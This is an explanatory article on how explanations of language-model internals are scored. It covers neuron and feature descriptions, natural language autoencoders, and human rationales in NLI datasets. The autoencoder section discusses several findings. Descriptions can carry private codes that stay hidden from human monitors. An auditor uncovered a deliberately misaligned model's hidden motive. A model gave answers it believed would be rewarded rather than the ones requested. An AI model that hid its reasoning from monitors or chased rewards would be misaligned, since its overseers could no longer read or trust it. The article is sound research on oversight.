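Compact proofs are difficult to extend to large models. Gross and colleagues developed the method on small networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful accounts led to tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was a build-up of small errors with no pattern. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the same direction. Brute force is impractical for long inputs. Gross estimates that checking every list of four numbers takes about a minute, while checking every list of 20 would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4.

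Two papers from 2026 prove narrower guarantees for language models, which hold for inputs close to the one studied, whereas the permutation proofs cover every input the network can receive. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a model. They calculate how far a stand-in's output can differ from the original's when words in a given sentence are replaced with synonyms. They work one layer at a time because current methods cannot handle a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something similar for attention mechanisms and describes the work on picking the largest number as the closest earlier attempt.

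## A neuron that responds to several concepts

Some neurons in the permutation network had a single role, such as checking whether object 5 ends up in place 1, but neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, or responsive to one concept. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, found that it responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to the indefinite articles "a" and "an". A description that mentions only quantities is true but incomplete, and the usual scores differ widely in how they treat that gap.

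### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents cats by the activations (1, 0), opera by (0, 1) and taxes by (0.7, 0.7). Neuron 1 responds to both cats and taxes, but later layers can distinguish them using neuron 2. This works only if texts rarely combine the concepts, because cats and opera together would give (1, 1), which looks like a strong signal for taxes.

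A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations:

rebuilt activations = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is, *d*ᵢ is that feature's direction and *b* is a constant. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few active features. In the example, a successful autoencoder would have one feature each for cats, opera and taxes. In practice, many autoencoder features still seem to respond to several concepts, so the problem of scoring their descriptions remains.

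### Simulation, detection and generation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. A language model uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

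Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI described alternatives that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. The passages should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write the description. In generation, a language model writes new passages from the description, and researchers check whether they activate the feature.

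A feature might fire on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is then too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI points out that simulation can miss the first error, since predicting activity on every "stop" may still give a high correlation. Generation can miss the second error. If every new passage contains "don't stop", the feature responds to all of them and "won't stop" is never tested.

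All three methods test descriptions of when a feature fires, but someone might instead want to know how it affects the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that fires on a seemingly unrelated mix of function words and punctuation, and makes the model more likely to write "her" or "she". "It promotes female pronouns" describes this feature's effect well but would fail a test of when it fires.

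### Precision and recall with two triggers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on about 0.01% of all tokens, all of them mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. Suppose that in a million tokens it fires on 60 about Socrates and 40 about Los Angeles, and that the text mentions neither anywhere else. Suppose also that the vague description "famous names" fits 2,000 tokens, including these 100.

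Precision is the share of description-matching tokens on which the feature fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Description | Tokens that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 60 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| Socrates or Los Angeles | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
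| Famous names | 2,000 | 5% | 100% | 10% |

Precision alone gives the first three descriptions the same score, and recall alone cannot distinguish the complete description from the vague one. Accuracy is even less useful, because the description "this feature never fires" is right about 99.99% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither trigger, and on those samples that description would get a perfect score.

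In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores for these weaknesses. They made correct descriptions too narrow by deleting half of the labels marking where the concept occurred, and too broad by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A score passed if it fell noticeably in more than 90% of cases in every test. Only five passed: F1, the closely related IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

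Correlation passed only when the test text was a random sample. It failed with the mixture that Bills and colleagues used, where half the text is passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Such a sample contains relatively few passages that could show that a description is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fire on all and only the inputs that match their GPT-4 descriptions. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, descriptions with very high simulation scores got relatively low F1 scores in that test.

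### How PRISM works

PRISM, the method that Kopf and colleagues applied to neuron 3815, gives every neuron five descriptions and two kinds of score:

1. Run a large collection of web text through the model and choose 1,000 passages spread evenly across the neuron's top 1% by average activation.
2. Convert each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and group passages with similar numbers into five clusters.
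3. Show a language model the 20 passages in each cluster that activate the neuron most, with the most active words highlighted, and ask for a short description of the common pattern.
4. For the description score, have a language model write ten passages from each description and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 other passages.
5. For the polysemanticity score, convert the five descriptions into lists of numbers and average the similarity of every pair. A low average suggests a polysemantic neuron.

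Sampling from the whole top 1% makes it easier to find a concept that activates the neuron strongly when another concept activates it even more. The main score for a description is the AUC, the chance that a passage written from the description activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen passage from the others. A useless description should score about 0.5.

The number of clusters is fixed at five, so a neuron that responds to one concept should get five similar descriptions. However, the polysemanticity score measures how similar the descriptions are, which also depends on how the language model wrote them. The clusters reflect the topics of whole passages, so a neuron that responds only to "the" might get separate descriptions about cooking, football and law if the language model gives too little weight to the highlighted words.

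In a small human check of these results, one co-author labelled the clusters for six features without seeing PRISM's descriptions and rated how polysemantic each feature seemed. The ratings correlated strongly with PRISM's scores, but the labels sometimes differed from the language model's. For one polysemantic neuron, both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents, but only the co-author's included separation and encryption, and only the language model's included recollection and personal experiences.

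### The chance level for the best of five

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM on 60 GPT-2 XL neurons from layers 0, 20 and 40, so the results don't include neuron 3815. They also gave each neuron descriptions taken at random from other neurons.

| Descriptions | AUC, best of five | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Randomly reassigned | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Older method, one description per neuron | – | 0.64 |

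PRISM scores 0.85 and the older method scores 0.64, but PRISM's score uses the best of five descriptions for each neuron, while the older method produces only one. Even when the descriptions are of the wrong neurons, the best of five scores 0.65. Evaluations must therefore compare a best match with the best match from the same number of random descriptions.

Extra attempts can raise the best score a lot even when the descriptions are random. If each description's score were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average would be 0.5, but the expected best of *n* scores would be *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 0.83 for five. Real scores are less spread out and may rise and fall together, so researchers have to measure the chance level for each test.

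PRISM's best description scores 0.20 above its chance level. Its average description scores 0.13 above the single-attempt chance level of 0.52, and the older description scores 0.12 above it, so a typical PRISM description is about as good as the older one. The gap of 0.20 is still good evidence that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits the neuron. A fairer comparison would give the older method five attempts too, or pick the best description using one set of passages and score it on another. PRISM did less well on autoencoder features. On features from the model Gemma 2, its best of five descriptions scored 0.54, while a rival method scored 0.58 with one.

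Neither the best nor the average score measures whether the descriptions cover all the concepts that activate the feature. Five descriptions that all mention Socrates and never Los Angeles could each get an AUC close to 1, because passages about Socrates activate the feature. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, this type of AUC often failed to penalise descriptions that were too narrow. They suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two.

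### Why one score can mislead

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each description four scores:

- **Clarity:** do passages written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary passages do?
- **Responsiveness:** do existing passages that express the concept activate the feature more than those that don't?
- **Purity:** are the feature's strong activations specific to the concept?
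- **Steering:** does changing the feature's activation make the model write more about the concept?

The paper calls the last score "faithfulness", but the score measures a feature's effect on the output, which is a narrower question than whether an explanation is accurate.

The description "Socrates" would have a clarity close to 1 but a purity of only about 0.6, because 40 of the feature's 100 firings are about Los Angeles. Adding Los Angeles to the description would raise the purity. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a description to cover unrelated topics as long as it names them all.

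One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will probably write about clothing, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was still close to the real concept.

Puri and colleagues also examined 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, described by a model trained to do well on simulation. Many descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Choosing by simulation score alone would therefore have favoured some descriptions that left out part of what the neuron responds to.

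*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives a similar example from a small Gemma 3 model. The neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its single description scored 0.93 in an automated test. A high score for one description is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to only one concept.

Steering scores were much lower than the others, averaging about 0.01 for Gemma 2 neurons and 0.17 for autoencoder features. A single neuron may have little influence on what the model writes, and the score doesn't work well for neurons that suppress a concept because it counts only increases. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a good description of when a feature fires also describes its effect.

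### Features that account for most of the activity

An average over thousands of features gives each the same weight, although some are far more active than others. In a benchmark of more than 600 sparse autoencoders, Zhang and Wang measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input *x*:

dominance of feature *i* = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all the features. They averaged this over many inputs, ranked the features and sampled separately from each quarter of the ranking. The method is called DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. Dominance affects which features enter the sample and how their results are combined, but not the score of any one feature.

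To score a feature, a language model first describes it in at most 15 words. A judge, also a language model, is then given the description and three examples, one each with high, medium and low activation, and tries to rank the examples by activation. The score is how often the judge ranks all three correctly, which random guessing would do one time in six.

The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and was statistically significant for five of the seven designs tested. It also remained when the descriptions could be longer. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where the firings of dominant features were less likely to fall within a single concept. This suggests that the lower scores may not be only a result of concepts being hard to put into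 words. Anyone who uses autoencoder features to explain a model's output should therefore check the dominant ones separately, because a mistake about one of them affects more of the explanation.

DAME avoids samples that contain neither Socrates nor Los Angeles, because it chooses examples according to the feature's activations. But it can still score an incomplete description above a complete one. Suppose the feature fires on 100 passages, and every mention of Socrates activates it more than any mention of Los Angeles. DAME reserves the 20 strongest passages for writing the description and draws the high and medium examples from the stronger half of the rest. Those two examples would both be about Socrates, and the low example would be about Los Angeles.

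A judge who reads only "Socrates" would put Los Angeles last and guess the order of the other two, which gives a score of about 50%. A judge who reads "Socrates or Los Angeles" would have no reason to prefer any order and would get about 17%. The complete description scores lower than the incomplete one unless it adds that Socrates has the stronger effect.

### One description or several?

Whether "Socrates or Los Angeles" is one explanation or two depends on what is being explained. "It mentions Socrates" can fully explain why the feature fired on a particular token. Explaining when the feature fires in general requires the whole list, which is then a single explanation with an "or" in it. This differs from Marta's loan refusal, where both reasons applied to the same decision, because a polysemantic feature usually needs only one of its triggers at a time.

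Precision and recall, as used here, treat every description as an answer to the general question. That is reasonable if the author meant that the feature fires on Socrates and nothing else. If the author meant only that Socrates is one trigger, the 60% recall shows that the description is incomplete but is no evidence that it is false. Oikarinen and colleagues also argue against scoring descriptions by their similarity to a single "correct" one, partly because many real neurons are polysemantic.

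A long enough list can fit anything. If a researcher lists every phrase on which a neuron fired, the list has perfect precision and recall on that text but may be useless for predicting the neuron's response to new text. Testing the list on held-out passages exposes this overfitting, and limiting its length discourages it.

Sometimes a broader concept describes a neuron better than a list. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" fits perfectly, while "animal" has a precision of only 50%. But "dog or cat" fits perfectly too, so we can't tell from these six pictures which description is better. Testing the neuron on a picture of a hamster could help. If the neuron fires, "pet" is better, because it covers a case that the list misses.

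The same test applies to neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives it three descriptions: the name "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), the names of towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of any towns in the world. If the neuron responds to any town, the third description covers the other two, which can add only that some towns activate it more strongly. Counting all three as separate concepts would then make the neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

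The number of concepts also depends on the method. PRISM always produces five descriptions. Liu and colleagues let the number vary and found an average of about five per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only two or three in two other models. The concepts listed for neuron 3815 may also overlap, since "a" can express a quantity of one. If the neuron fires on "a" in "a year" and "a dozen" but not in "a strange idea", "quantities" may cover both entries. If it fires on all three, the article needs its own entry.

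## Descriptions of activations scored by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes all the activations at one layer and one token, whereas a description of one feature covers only a small part of what a network represents at any moment. Researchers can score an NLA's description without an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two extra copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns the activations into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activations from those paragraphs alone. The description scores higher the closer this estimate is to the original activations.

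In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. But the description also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the poem. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this false quotation as an example of how NLAs can be wrong.

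### How training and scoring work

Let *h* be the original activation (a long list of numbers), *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation over many texts. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) / (average squared distance from *h* to *h̄*).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose three activations are the single numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the reconstructor returns 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors average 2/3. Guessing the average, 4, every time would give 8/3, so the FVE is 1 − (2/3)/(8/3) = 0.75.

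Training has two stages. In the first, called the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many text snippets. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning too, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from how it wrote after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

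The second stage is purely reference-free scoring, since nobody specifies what a description should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't even require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

The descriptions carry information about the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When different models received the same prompt, the descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the prompt can't account for the difference. In a test by Anthropic, an automated auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts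 with an NLA and under 3% without one.

### Different descriptions with the same score

Suppose an activation is a single number. According to one description, it is either +1 or −1, with equal chance. According to another, it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so values near 0 are the most common, whereas the first description rules out 0.

If the reconstructor guesses *g*, its expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance from *g* to the mean, which is 1 + *g*² for both descriptions. The best guess is therefore 0, with an expected error of 1, so the two descriptions get the same score even with a perfect reconstructor. A true description with the value +1 would allow an error of 0. Extra information improves the expected score only if it changes the best guess.

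Real NLAs scale every activation to length 1 and compare directions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains. The lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, μ is zero and the error is 2. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities but leaves μ at zero and the error at 2.

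Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a description can also be false without lowering its reconstruction score. If a verbaliser swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, every score stays the same, but people who read the descriptions will think of the wrong animal. Equal scores also don't show whether several descriptions are all true of an activation, as "a dog" and "an animal" can be, or only one is.

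Private codes like this do occur in small experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor relied on the false statements far less but still used the true ones.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording. But paraphrasing preserves the claims, including false ones, so the test could miss a code in the claims themselves. Denamganaï exchanged the reconstructors of two released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma 3 12B, but not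 in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

Many details have little effect on the score. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, the reconstructions were 84% of the way from chance to a perfect match. They stayed accurate when the descriptions were paraphrased but not when content words were removed, so they seem to depend mostly on the general gist.

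### Confabulation during training

One text that Lek and colleagues used says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly said that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Inventing details like this is called confabulation. A single mark for quality would hide the fact that the description was partly informative, so Lek and colleagues had a language model judge three things separately:

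- **Recoverable information:** the judge sees only the description and answers questions about the source text, picks the text's real continuation from ten options, or predicts whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- **Contextual support:** the judge also sees the source text and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- **Writing quality:** the judge sees only the description and counts unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

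They retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B. To check that descriptions conveyed more than the topic, they used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer 2 to 3 times as much probability with the right description as with the other text's description. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. Most of the increase came from the wrong description misleading the judge more, though the right one also became more helpful.

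Unsupported claims and writing defects increased too. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't establish that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. They had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

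Contextual support is also an imperfect guide to whether a description is true of the activation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it, which led researchers to faulty training data in which translated prompts had untranslated answers. A judge comparing "the user is a Russian speaker" with the prompt would probably call it unsupported, even though it seems to have been a good description of what the model represented. Lek and colleagues left claims about hidden computation out of their measure partly because the source text can't be used to check them.

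Longer training can also remove information that auditors want. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a judge could tell from the descriptions when a passage of prose was written. The judge's performance improved early in training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor may crowd out equally true details that would help a person.

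### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. The reward combines the errors over a range of noise levels.

This can separate the two descriptions that tied earlier. Suppose the activation is +1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has changed it to 0.5. Given the description "+1 or −1", +1 is about 55 times as likely as −1, and the best estimate is 0.96. Given the description "normal, with mean 0 and variance 1", the best estimate is 0.4. The squared errors are about 0.001 and 0.36, so the more informative description now scores better.

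The table compares the two methods after training.

| Model | Method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
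| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 8.5 to 17 percentage points lower, and it preserved most of the useful information. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma.

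Most claims still lacked support. Standard training raised the rate of unsupported claims by up to 11 points from its level after the warm start, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level. Much of the confabulation was therefore present before training with either reward began. Flow-NLA's reward doesn't check claims against the text either, so a verbaliser and reconstructor that both swapped "cat" and "dog" would get the same reward. Lek and colleagues also caution that the training runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to credit the whole improvement to the new reward.

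### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description should both identify an activation and say what it does, but that reconstruction tests only the identification. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second says what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

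In their other example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it represents Texas internally before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both correctly describe Texas, so either would tell someone which state the model was representing. The first is better for someone who wants to know why the model said "Austin", because only it shows how the model got from the question to the answer. The two would still score equally if the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each.

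Experiments that edit descriptions may not answer this objection. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation clearly influenced the choice, but might have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

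The reply is right about this experiment, though other interventions might distinguish these possibilities. Šekrst and Geld recommend testing a sample of such claims by changing the model's activations, and reporting them separately from the content that only identifies the activation. Their argument means that a high FVE is no evidence that NLA descriptions are right about what activations do, but it doesn't establish that the descriptions are usually wrong.

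Denamganaï measured a related gap. For 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a language model wrote a true account and eight false ones that changed one or two details, such as "copyright" for "trademark". A judge then had to pick out the true account. The evidence was scored by how much it improved the judge's ranking, with 0% set at the result for mismatched evidence and 100% at a perfect ranking.

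The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the NLA's description, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The NLA scored much higher when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, reaching 58% to 74% for Qwen across several ways of using the description or the activation. The descriptions were therefore useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but poor for determining the details.

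### Where human expectations come back in

The verbaliser first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then trains without reference text in the second stage. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, without seeing the activations, following a prompt to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" when predicting the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces "unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted through training. If several descriptions reconstruct an activation equally well, the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it may determine which one the verbaliser learns.

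Denamganaï cites some direct evidence for this, an experiment in which researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from normal summaries and another from deliberately implausible ones. The final FVEs were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Training for reconstruction did not correct the second NLA's bad start, and the first NLA's figure fell during that training from 21% after the warm start.

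The same researchers also found that training can remove an irrelevant bias. They ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 of about 780 updates. When they instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 updates. These remarks took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text may survive training, because the reconstructor can learn to use them.

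Both tests used one small model and compared ordinary summaries with bad or biased ones, and even the implausible summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A more direct test of whether the warm start chooses between *correct* descriptions would be to train two verbalisers on equally accurate summaries, one set about grammar, say, and the other about the writer's intentions. If both reached the same FVE but kept their different subjects, the choice would have come from the summaries. One result suggests this, since an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about the final word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

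Attempts to reduce confabulation can also bring expectations back in. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8 for claims that matched the source text or likely continuations of it. The descriptions became substantially more accurate when they used this reward only for the last 50 updates, but vague when they used it throughout training. For a notice about Korean classes, the standard NLA's description included the wrong universities, while the description from the NLA with the extra reward referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

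That description is true but would fit many other notices, and the judge was supposed to give almost no credit for vagueness. It was also instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The extra reward therefore gives no direct reason to trust an NLA's descriptions of a model's plans or suspicions, which auditors often want to know about.

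## Human-written reasons for the same judgement

An NLA's descriptions start from summaries that another model wrote, but answer keys for written explanations usually come from people, who often reach the same judgement for different reasons. Researchers have recorded this in detail for natural language inference. In this task, an annotator decides whether, given one sentence (the premise), another (the hypothesis) is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

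Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, quote two annotators who chose contradiction for the same item but gave different reasons. The premise is a remark by someone who gets sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator wrote that the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. The other argued that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third annotator chose neutral, because the same person might also complain about the heat. These reasons explain why a label fits two sentences, not what happens inside a model.

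### How three datasets collected reasons

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed workers sentence pairs that already had labels. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a reason using at least half of them. Each training pair got one reason, and each validation or test pair got three. For an entailment, the reason had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise. For a contradiction, one conflict was enough, because a single conflict makes the hypothesis false, just as a low income was enough to refuse Marta's loan. A contradiction can therefore have several sufficient reasons.

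The e-SNLI workers justified labels that other people had chosen. For the LiveNLI dataset, Jiang and colleagues asked each annotator to choose a label and explain that choice. They collected 1,415 reasons for 122 items, with at least ten per item. In about 13% of items, annotators chose the same label for very different reasons.

A reason that only a minority of annotators give may be sound or a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second round of annotation to tell the two apart. Four annotators first wrote 1,933 reasons for their labels on 500 items. At least a month later, each annotator read all the reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Annotators endorsed 89% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators endorsed 83% of the reasons.

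VariErr treats a label as an error if nobody who chose it still endorses their own reason. In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction because the text says cents, not $5, but rejected this reason in the second round. Two others accepted the reason, but the label still counts as an error. The annotator seems right to have rejected it, since a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. But the same rule would discard a good reason if its author lost confidence in it.

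### Eight kinds of reason

*LITEX* (2025) sorts reasons into eight categories.

| Category | Example of a reason |
|---|---|
| Coreference | The man in the black shirt is the man in the black T-shirt |
| Syntactic | The hypothesis rephrases the premise |
| Semantic | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | A girl who takes off her shoes becomes barefoot |
| Absence of mention | The premise says nothing about a lake |
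| Logical structure conflict | Three is not two |
| Factual knowledge | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | A girl in a blue dress need not be a flower girl |

Two annotators who sorted the same 201 reasons reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.862, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 1,002 e-SNLI items in the main sample, 61% had reasons from more than one category. The share was 78% for entailments, 57% for contradictions and 48% for neutral items.

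These figures are far above LiveNLI's 13%, partly because a change of category doesn't always mean a different reason. In one item, a person is standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. Two annotators gave the same reason, that being with the pile implies being near it, but one answer went under "semantic" and the other under "inferential knowledge". Different reasons can also share a category, for example when they describe separate conflicts between a premise and a hypothesis.

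Highlighted words are a worse guide to an annotator's reasons. Two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" in the same item, but one explained that people don't usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A score based on highlights would treat these as the same explanation. It could also treat one explanation as two, because people can highlight different words when giving the same reason. On a scale where 1 means identical words, two annotators who highlighted the words supporting a given explanation overlapped by 0.89 with each other, but only by 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights.

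*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, comparing four annotators in each dataset. Even when all four chose the same label, only 62% of pairs of reasons in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr shared a category. Annotators also favoured different categories. In LiveNLI, one relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of reasons and another in 16%, so an answer key written by either would penalise a model that reasoned like the other.

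Annotators can also give the same reason but choose different labels. In one example, the premise is that an author began with some hunches about agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators pointed out that this isn't in the premise, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction.

A person's reason can also change with the evidence. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked the same people to judge a hypothesis from a photo's caption and later from the photo itself. They compared reasons for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 391 cases, someone kept the same label and gave reasons clear enough to compare. The reason changed in 157 of these cases (40%). Reasons written for captions may therefore be unreliable as reference answers for photos, but an earlier photo dataset took most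 of its reasons from e-SNLI, where they were written for captions.

### Four references, two reasons

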